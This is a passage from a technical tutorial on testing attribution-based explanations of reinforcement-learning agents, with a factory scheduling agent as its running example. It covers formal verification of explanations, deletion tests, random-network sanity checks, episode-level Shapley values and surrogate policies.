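The extra units also make the buffer fuller, which might affect the decision by itself. In a control run, the researcher could add the same number of units of product 3, which the agent never made that week. This raises the fill level just as much but doesn't reduce the shortage of product 8, so the agent should still switch. If it stays with product 5 here too, the fuller buffer may be the reason. The buffer was always more than three-quarters full, so the researcher would first have to check that the extra units fit.

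Overwriting only the stock input, though simpler, would show whether the network uses that input rather than what the agent would do with full shelves.

Raising the stock in small steps would also test the setup hypothesis. If the agent tries to avoid changeovers, it should stop choosing product 8 at a lower stock when product 5 came last than when product 8 came last. In the recorded data, the agent continued with product 8 while the product's criticality fell to 0.716. The researcher could set the same criticality in the state before the switch and see whether the agent still changes over.

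The test concerns only one decision. If the simulation continues, the agent may well switch to product 8 a few lots later, once the extra stock has run down, but this would not count against the claim.

### Proving that some inputs fix the decision

State edits cover only the states that somebody tries. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, search for inputs that provably fix the agent's decision whatever values the other inputs take. If the network N chooses action a in state s, a set of inputs E is an explanation in this sense when, for every possible input x,

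(xᵢ = sᵢ for every i in E) ⇒ N(x) = a.

Suppose a factory agent adds up points and makes item A if the total is at least 2. Low stock of A gives 2 points, demand for A gives 1, and a previous lot of A gives 1. All three conditions hold in the state to be explained. Low stock alone gives enough points for the agent to make A, whatever the other inputs are. Demand and the previous lot together also give enough, even if stock is high.

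A state edit instead tests whether the agent would have acted differently with more stock. In this state, it would still make A with full shelves. "It made A because stock was low" is therefore formally proven if "because" means that low stock was enough, but refuted by the edit if "because" means that the agent would otherwise have made something else.

To check a set, Bassan and colleagues use a *verifier*, a program that searches for an input that keeps the values in the set but leads to a different action. Such an input refutes the proposed explanation. If the verifier proves that none exists, the explanation holds for all inputs, which is a stronger result than passing a few tests.

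A simple procedure starts with all the inputs and tries to drop them one at a time, keeping only those without which the decision could change. The result is *minimal*, meaning that none of the remaining inputs can be dropped, but it may not be the smallest explanation. In the example, the procedure ends with demand and the previous lot if it tries to drop low stock first, but with only low stock if it tries that input last.

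To find the smallest explanation, Bassan and colleagues first look for groups of inputs that can change the decision if their values change together. In the example, one group is stock and demand, and the other is stock and the previous lot. Every explanation must contain at least one input from each group, because otherwise the whole group could vary and change the decision. Stock is in both groups, so stock alone is the smallest explanation.

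An explanation of a sequence of decisions lists inputs at each step that together fix all the actions. The most direct method joins copies of the network, one for each step, into one large network, but this is slow. Explaining each step separately is fast but lists more inputs than necessary, because it ignores how one state leads to the next. For example, once an explanation has fixed the first action as making product 5, it doesn't need to list at the second step that product 5 was the last one made.

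Bassan and colleagues use such transition rules in an incremental method. They hold all inputs at the later steps fixed and drop as many inputs as they can from the first step. They then keep the remaining first-step inputs, add the rules linking the first step to the second, and drop inputs from the second step in the same way. Because the earlier actions are already guaranteed, each check needs only one copy of the network. To find the smallest explanation, another method identifies groups of inputs that can change an action and traces them back through the earlier steps.

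They tested these methods on GridWorld, in which an agent with 8 inputs moves around obstacles to a target:

| Method | Result | Average time | Average number of inputs listed | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined copies | Minimal | 304 s | 33 | 98% |
| Separate steps | Not necessarily minimal | 1 s | 34 | 99.9% |
| Incremental | Minimal | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% |
| Joined copies | Smallest | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% |
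| Incremental | Smallest | 1,396 s | 7 | 17.9% |
| Tracing groups backwards | Smallest | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |

Each average covers only the runs that the method solved in time, so the sizes in different rows are not all based on the same runs. In one run of 8 steps and 64 input values, five values were enough to determine the whole path. These were four of the location inputs at the first step and one sensor reading at the sixth.

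Bassan and colleagues also compared their explanations with those of popular methods that offer no proof. These methods could handle larger problems but often returned sets of inputs that did not determine the decision.

A proof covers every state the verifier may consider, including impossible ones unless somebody rules them out. For the scheduling agent, the verifier might find an impossible counterexample in which two products both came last. The explanation would then have to list an extra input that no real state requires.

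Size is a greater obstacle. Checking a neural network in this way is NP-complete, and the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Bassan and colleagues tested agents with 8 or 9 inputs on runs of at most 14 steps, allowed three hours per step, and left larger systems to future work. The longest GridWorld run contains 112 input values, while the scheduling agent's 103 decisions, with 33 inputs each, contain 3,399. Someone also has to write the transition rules as constraints, and in the factory these would have to include the schedules of four assembly stations.

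## Checking the attribution method itself

A state edit tests one claim about one decision. A researcher with attributions for a hundred decisions cannot test every claim this way, so they need to check whether the attribution method reflects the agent at all. Four common tests are removing the inputs that the method ranks highest, comparing the agent with an untrained network, retraining the agent from a different random start, and comparing several methods.

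Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, used all four on networks that plan delivery routes. A vehicle must serve 50 customers, each with a location, a demand and a delivery time window. The network picks one customer after another, much as the scheduling agent picks products. Afifi compared six solvers, which combine three designs for the *encoder* (the part that reads the problem) with two ways of handling choices that break a rule, such as arriving too late. Three solvers cannot make such choices, and the other three lost reward for making them in training. Afifi computed the attributions with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

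### Removing the top-ranked inputs

A *deletion test* checks whether the inputs with the largest attributions matter to the decision:

1. Rank the inputs by the size of their attributions.
2. Replace the top-ranked ones with neutral values, such as averages.
3. Run the network again and record whether the decision changes and how far its score falls.
4. Do the same with randomly chosen inputs, for comparison.

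An *insertion test* works in the opposite direction. It starts with every input set to a neutral value and restores the top-ranked inputs first, which should soon bring back the original decision.

Afifi removed whole nodes, each being a customer or the depot with all its features. Removing the node with the largest gradient attribution changed about 47% to 52% of decisions, depending on the solver. Afifi did not remove random nodes for comparison, so it is hard to tell how good this result is. The top node may also often be the customer that the network was about to choose, in which case we would expect the vehicle to go elsewhere once that customer's data have changed.

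Removing three nodes instead of one changed slightly more decisions, but it lowered the log-probability of the original choice by less in all six solvers. Perhaps some of the extra nodes were alternatives to the chosen customer, so removing them raised its probability again.

The choice of neutral value can decide which attribution method appears correct. In the earlier example, where the score is 3 − 2 × stock and the shelves are empty, the stock has an Input x Gradient attribution of 0 but a Shapley value of +1 against a baseline of 0.5. "Removing" the stock by setting it to 0 leaves the score unchanged, which agrees with Input x Gradient, while setting it to 0.5 lowers the score from 3 to 2, which agrees with the Shapley value. The replaced values may also form an impossible state, and the network's response to such a state means little.

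Afifi also made a more precise prediction, using the gradient of the difference in score between the two best choices to estimate how far an input must change before the second choice wins. For example, if product 8 beats product 5 by 0.6 points and each unit of stock reduces this lead by 2 points, then 0.3 units more stock should close the gap. Afifi's program tried up to three such changes per decision, each 5% larger than estimated, and ran the network again. It found a change that switched the choice, or that made a forbidden choice permissible, in 32% to 49% of steps. Not all the remaining steps are failed predictions, because the program considered only seven kinds of change and rejected very large ones.

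### Comparing the agent with an untrained network

Afifi takes the next test from a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A researcher replaces the agent's trained weights with random numbers, recalculates the attributions for the same inputs and compares the results. Because the random network has learned nothing about the task, the agent's attributions are not evidence of what it learned if they look like the random network's. Leavitt and Morcos describe some saliency maps with this problem.

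Input x Gradient is at particular risk of failing this test, because the inputs stay the same while the weights change. Suppose three inputs are 1, 0.1 and 0.01:

| Input | Trained slope | Trained attribution | Random slope | Random attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.004 |

Both networks give the same ranking because it comes from the input values, even though the trained network is most sensitive to the third input and least sensitive to the first. In the factory, the seven zeros in the code for the last product would likewise get zero attribution from any network.

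The attributions in the table are still arithmetically correct. If both networks are linear, each attribution is the input's exact contribution relative to a baseline of zero. Failing the test therefore shows that a method's ranking doesn't distinguish a trained agent from an untrained one, but the method may still calculate its attributions correctly.

Instead of comparing the attributions themselves, Afifi compared the results of the deletion test:

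| Encoder | Choices changed, trained | Choices changed, random weights | Agreement between seeds on the main feature family |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT (attention) | 47% | 27% | 95–99% |
| UNIMP (graph) | 49% | 12% | 63–81% |
| UNIMPMOE (graph, with specialised subnetworks) | 47% | 14% | 63–89% |

Afifi concludes that all three encoders pass, but that part of the attention encoder's result comes from its architecture. This seems reasonable as a claim about the encoder, but the comparison is harder to interpret as a test of the attribution method. A perfect method would find the most important node in any network, so a high rate with random weights would not count against the method. The low rates for the graph encoders may mean only that no single node matters much to an untrained graph network.

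### Training the agent again

The right-hand column of the table comes from a stability test. Training starts from random weights, and the *seed* is the number that determines them. Afifi trained each solver with four seeds and compared the explanations for all six pairs of networks. The explanations matched on the most important node only about half the time, but matched more often on the main *feature family*, such as time windows or demand.

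Agreement may be low because the method is unstable or because the four networks have learned to decide in different ways, in which case their explanations ought to differ. Checking how often the networks choose the same customer would help to separate these causes. High agreement does not prove faithfulness, since a method that always returned the same feature would be perfectly stable. The attention encoder had the most stable feature family but did worst in the comparison with random weights.

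Whether it matters that explanations vary between training runs depends on the claim. "This agent switched because product 8 was running short" is a claim about one network, so a second agent that switches for another reason would not refute it. To support the claim that "agents trained on this reward learn to watch the stock", researchers need to test agents trained with several seeds. Fixing the random seed, as Fischer and colleagues advise, lets others repeat the calculation but cannot show whether another training run would lead to the same explanation.

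### Equal scores and different explanations

Afifi's three attribution methods did almost equally well in the deletion test. Averaged over the six solvers, the share of decisions that changed when the top node was removed differed by at most 0.02. But the methods highlighted different feature families:

| Method | Attention encoder | Graph encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Capacity and demand, about 60% | Geometry |
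| Integrated Gradients | Time windows, over 40% | Geometry, over 50% |

DeepLIFT shifted the largest share to features that describe the state of the route so far, especially in the solvers that had learned the rules through penalties.

Afifi infers that equally faithful attributions can give different explanations. The deletion test does not quite support this, because it removed whole nodes. If all three methods pick customer 12, removing that customer has the same effect each time, even if one method assigns the importance to the customer's demand and another to the time window. The test shows that the methods are about equally good at finding important nodes. A researcher would have to change the demand and the time window separately to find out which method is right about the features.

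Disagreement of this kind is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means they rank the features in the same order. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements.

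Agreement between methods is weak evidence if the methods are closely related. For example, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the network layer by layer, gives the same result as Input x Gradient in ReLU networks without bias terms. Their agreement in these networks is mathematically guaranteed, so it provides no evidence about the agent.

This weakens the case for preferring DeepSHAP to Input x Gradient because it matched more of the scheduling hypotheses. A dispatcher who expected time windows to matter most could choose Integrated Gradients for the attention solver on the same grounds, and one who expected demand to matter most could choose plain gradients. Both would find their expectations confirmed, and neither would have reason to switch methods based on the deletion scores. Afifi did not test DeepSHAP or Input x Gradient, so the two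 may well differ in faithfulness, but counting how many expectations each one matches cannot show which is more faithful.

A direct comparison of the two methods would use the decisions in which the scheduling agent changed products. For each method, the researcher would replace the top-ranked input and measure how far the chosen product's lead over the runner-up falls. Both methods would need the same replacement value, explained output and number of replaced inputs. The researcher would also replace randomly chosen inputs as a control.

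### One decision or a whole episode

Deleting an input for one decision shows its effect on the next action, but not whether the agent still reaches its goal, because the agent may correct a bad action later or a small error may grow. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) therefore reruns the whole episode after each deletion.

The study examined OpenVLA-OFT, a robot policy, on 30 simulated tasks. The policy receives images from two cameras, the robot's position data and a text instruction, and it plans eight actions at a time. Its developers trained it to imitate recorded demonstrations, so it is not a reinforcement-learning agent and has no reward from which to derive hypotheses, but the test needs only a policy and a simulator.

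Kim and Park divide each episode into three to six phases, placing the boundaries where the robot's movements change. A *block* is one type of input during one phase, such as the wrist camera during the first phase. They remove a block by replacing its images or position data with averages, or the instruction with empty text. The robot continues from wherever its altered actions have taken it, with fresh camera images, and they record whether it completes the task. They calculate a Shapley value for each block from 128 random orderings. With 12 to 24 blocks, this takes 1,664 to 3,200 runs per task.

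To compare this ranking with others, they removed or restored the top one to five blocks and ran the episodes again. Higher scores are better in both tests:

| How blocks are ranked | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for task success (IMPACT-VLA) | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| The same, but within one phase at a time | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Loss of success when only this block is missing | 0.780 | 0.017 |
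| Change in the immediate action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Ranking blocks by their effect on the immediate action works much better than chance but less well than the full method in both tests, a difference Kim and Park found statistically clear. In the deletion test, they found no clear difference between their method and removing one block at a time, which takes much less computation. Insertion scores are low for every ranking because a robot rarely completes a task with only a few blocks intact.

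The comparison favours IMPACT-VLA because the method ranks blocks by their effect on task success, and the evaluation uses the same measure and the same replacement values. The one-step ranking is meant to identify what determines the next action, and its lower score doesn't mean that it fails to do so. Similarly, an attribution for an action probability need not explain the return.

Re-running episodes also shows that one input can make up for another. In pairs where an earlier and a later block seemed redundant, the later block raised the success rate by 0.025 on average when the earlier one was present and by 0.082 when it was missing. Part of this difference comes from how Kim and Park selected the pairs, since they called a pair redundant if the later block helped more without the earlier one. But when they retested the strongest redundant pairs in new runs, the effect persisted on average,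 though less consistently across pairs.

In the factory, hiding the stock level of product 8 from the agent for one decision might make it stay with product 5. If it then switches one lot later, final assembly may never stand idle, so the stock level would affect that decision but hardly change the week's result.

### Why criteria rank explanations in opposite orders

Even for a single decision, the result can depend on how the researcher scores the test. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness already disagreed about the factory agent's last product and stock, and Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which infidelity prefers a third explanation. A model has four inputs and a score of 20. Removing one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each explanation assigns attributions to the four inputs, and its two largest attributions determine which pair it names as most important:

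| Attributions | Pair named | Infidelity (low is good) | Drop if only the pair remains (low is good) | Drop if the pair is removed (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Infidelity here compares each attribution with the drop from removing that input alone, so the first explanation gets a perfect score. The other two columns measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness for pairs of inputs. Removing input 3 causes a drop of 2 points and removing input 4 causes a drop of 1, but removing both causes a drop of 19. Either input can largely substitute for the other, which testing inputs one at a time cannot reveal.

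Two of the numbers come from the same measurement, in which only inputs 1 and 2 remain and the score is 1. This counts against the first explanation, because the pair it names is not enough to support the decision. It also counts in favour of the third explanation, because the score falls sharply without inputs 3 and 4.

Shanklin and colleagues, who want the use of an explanation to decide the criterion, sort eight established criteria into three groups. These correspond to different claims about the factory:

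- "More stock would lower the score by this much" calls for a comparison of predicted and observed changes.
- "Without the shortage, the score would have been much lower" calls for a deletion test.
- "The shortage alone was enough" calls for a test that keeps only the stock and replaces everything else.

Researchers should choose which of the three tests to report before they see the results. Otherwise they can run all three and report only the one that favours their preferred method, just as they could try several attribution methods and pick the most favourable.

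### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because many methods produce convincing explanations even for networks with random weights. With 33 inputs and eight products, a single decision of the scheduling agent has 264 attributions. A 5% significance threshold would flag about 13 of these even if none of them meant anything.

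The paper's remedy is to turn the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The researcher chooses a number T that measures how well the explanation does, calculates it for the trained network and repeats the whole analysis on B random networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, it is about 0.01.

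For the scheduling agent, T could be the number of correct signs among the ten largest Input x Gradient attributions for making product 5. Eight of those signs were correct. If 30 of 100 random networks also had eight or more, p would be 31/101, or about 0.31, and the match would mean little. Random networks are a better comparison than coin tosses because they receive the same related inputs as the agent and go through the same attribution method.

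The paper suggests a different T for attribution methods, the correlation between attributions and the measured effects of interventions. This would be a poor test of whether a method is faithful, because a perfectly faithful method would have a correlation of 1 in the trained network and in every random one, so p would also be 1 and the method would fail.

The paper's own experiments test small classifiers called probes, not attributions or reinforcement learning. In one experiment, probes used a language model's activity to predict whether a film review was positive. They beat random guessing at every layer, but did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of the model. In another experiment, which predicted parts of speech, probes did significantly better than those on the random versions only at the middle layers. The information was partly present in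 the words themselves and was still available in an untrained network, so a comparison with guessing alone would have suggested that the model had learned it.

Randomising every weight is a weak test, since almost any trained scheduling agent differs from a random network. The paper also suggests comparing against partly trained networks. For the setup hypothesis, an agent trained without the setup penalty would be an even more informative comparison. If its attributions also showed that the previous lot makes the agent favour another lot of the same product, the penalty could not be the reason.

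Comparison with random networks does not help choose between explanations that fit the trained network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers this the deeper problem. Suppose two units in the scheduling network both become active when stock is low, and either is enough to make the agent choose item A. Switching off one of them changes nothing, so an explanation that names only the first unit fits the agent's behaviour as well as one that names only the second. More recordings won't settle the matter, but activating each unit separately while stock is high would, by showing that either can trigger the choice. The paper recommends that until someone runs this kind of test, researchers report every explanation that fits, along with the uncertainty and the kind of claim the evidence supports.

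### Turning attributions into a policy that can act

Some researchers go further and use attributions to build a *surrogate*, a simple policy that people can read and that can play in the agent's place. In SILVER, a method by Li, Siddique and Cao, the surrogate is a regression formula for agents with two actions. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extend it to agents with more actions:

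1. Record 1,000 episodes and calculate the SHAP values of 16 features for each state. The features come from a network that compresses the game's picture.
2. Sort these lists of SHAP values into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, find a state whose SHAP values lie about halfway between them. Ms. Pacman has nine actions and therefore 36 such states.
4. Ask the agent what it would do in each of these states.
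5. Fit a decision tree or a regression formula to the answers.

*Fidelity* here is the share of states in which the surrogate and the agent choose the same action. It was a poor guide to how well the surrogate plays. In Ms. Pacman, one surrogate agreed with its agent 82.9% of the time but scored much lower than the agent. In Road Runner, another agreed only 54.7% of the time and scored higher than the agent it was meant to explain. This can happen because a few wrong moves can lose a game, while many others make no difference.

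Agreement is also weak evidence about the attributions. SHAP values affect Qian and Zhao's surrogate only through the choice of training states, and comparing it with a tree trained on 36 randomly chosen states would show whether that choice helps. The later *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) trains its surrogate on all recorded states and the agent's actions in them, without using the SHAP values. The surrogate would therefore be just as good if all the SHAP values were wrong.

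High agreement can also be trivial. One of the Ms. Pacman agents that Qian and colleagues recorded took the same action throughout, so a surrogate that always takes that action would match it perfectly. The scheduling agent changed products only six times, so the rule "make the same product again" would agree with it in 96 of the 102 decisions after the first (94%) without using stock or demand. The rule would be wrong at all six switches, which are the decisions planners want explained.

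Perfect agreement would not show that a surrogate uses the same inputs as the agent. The two networks in the two-state factory always agreed, although one used only stock and the other only demand. A better test is to edit the state in the same way for both the surrogate and the agent. If adding stock of product 8 makes the agent stay with product 5 but does not change the tree's choice, the tree does not use stock as the agent does, even if they always agreed in the recorded week.
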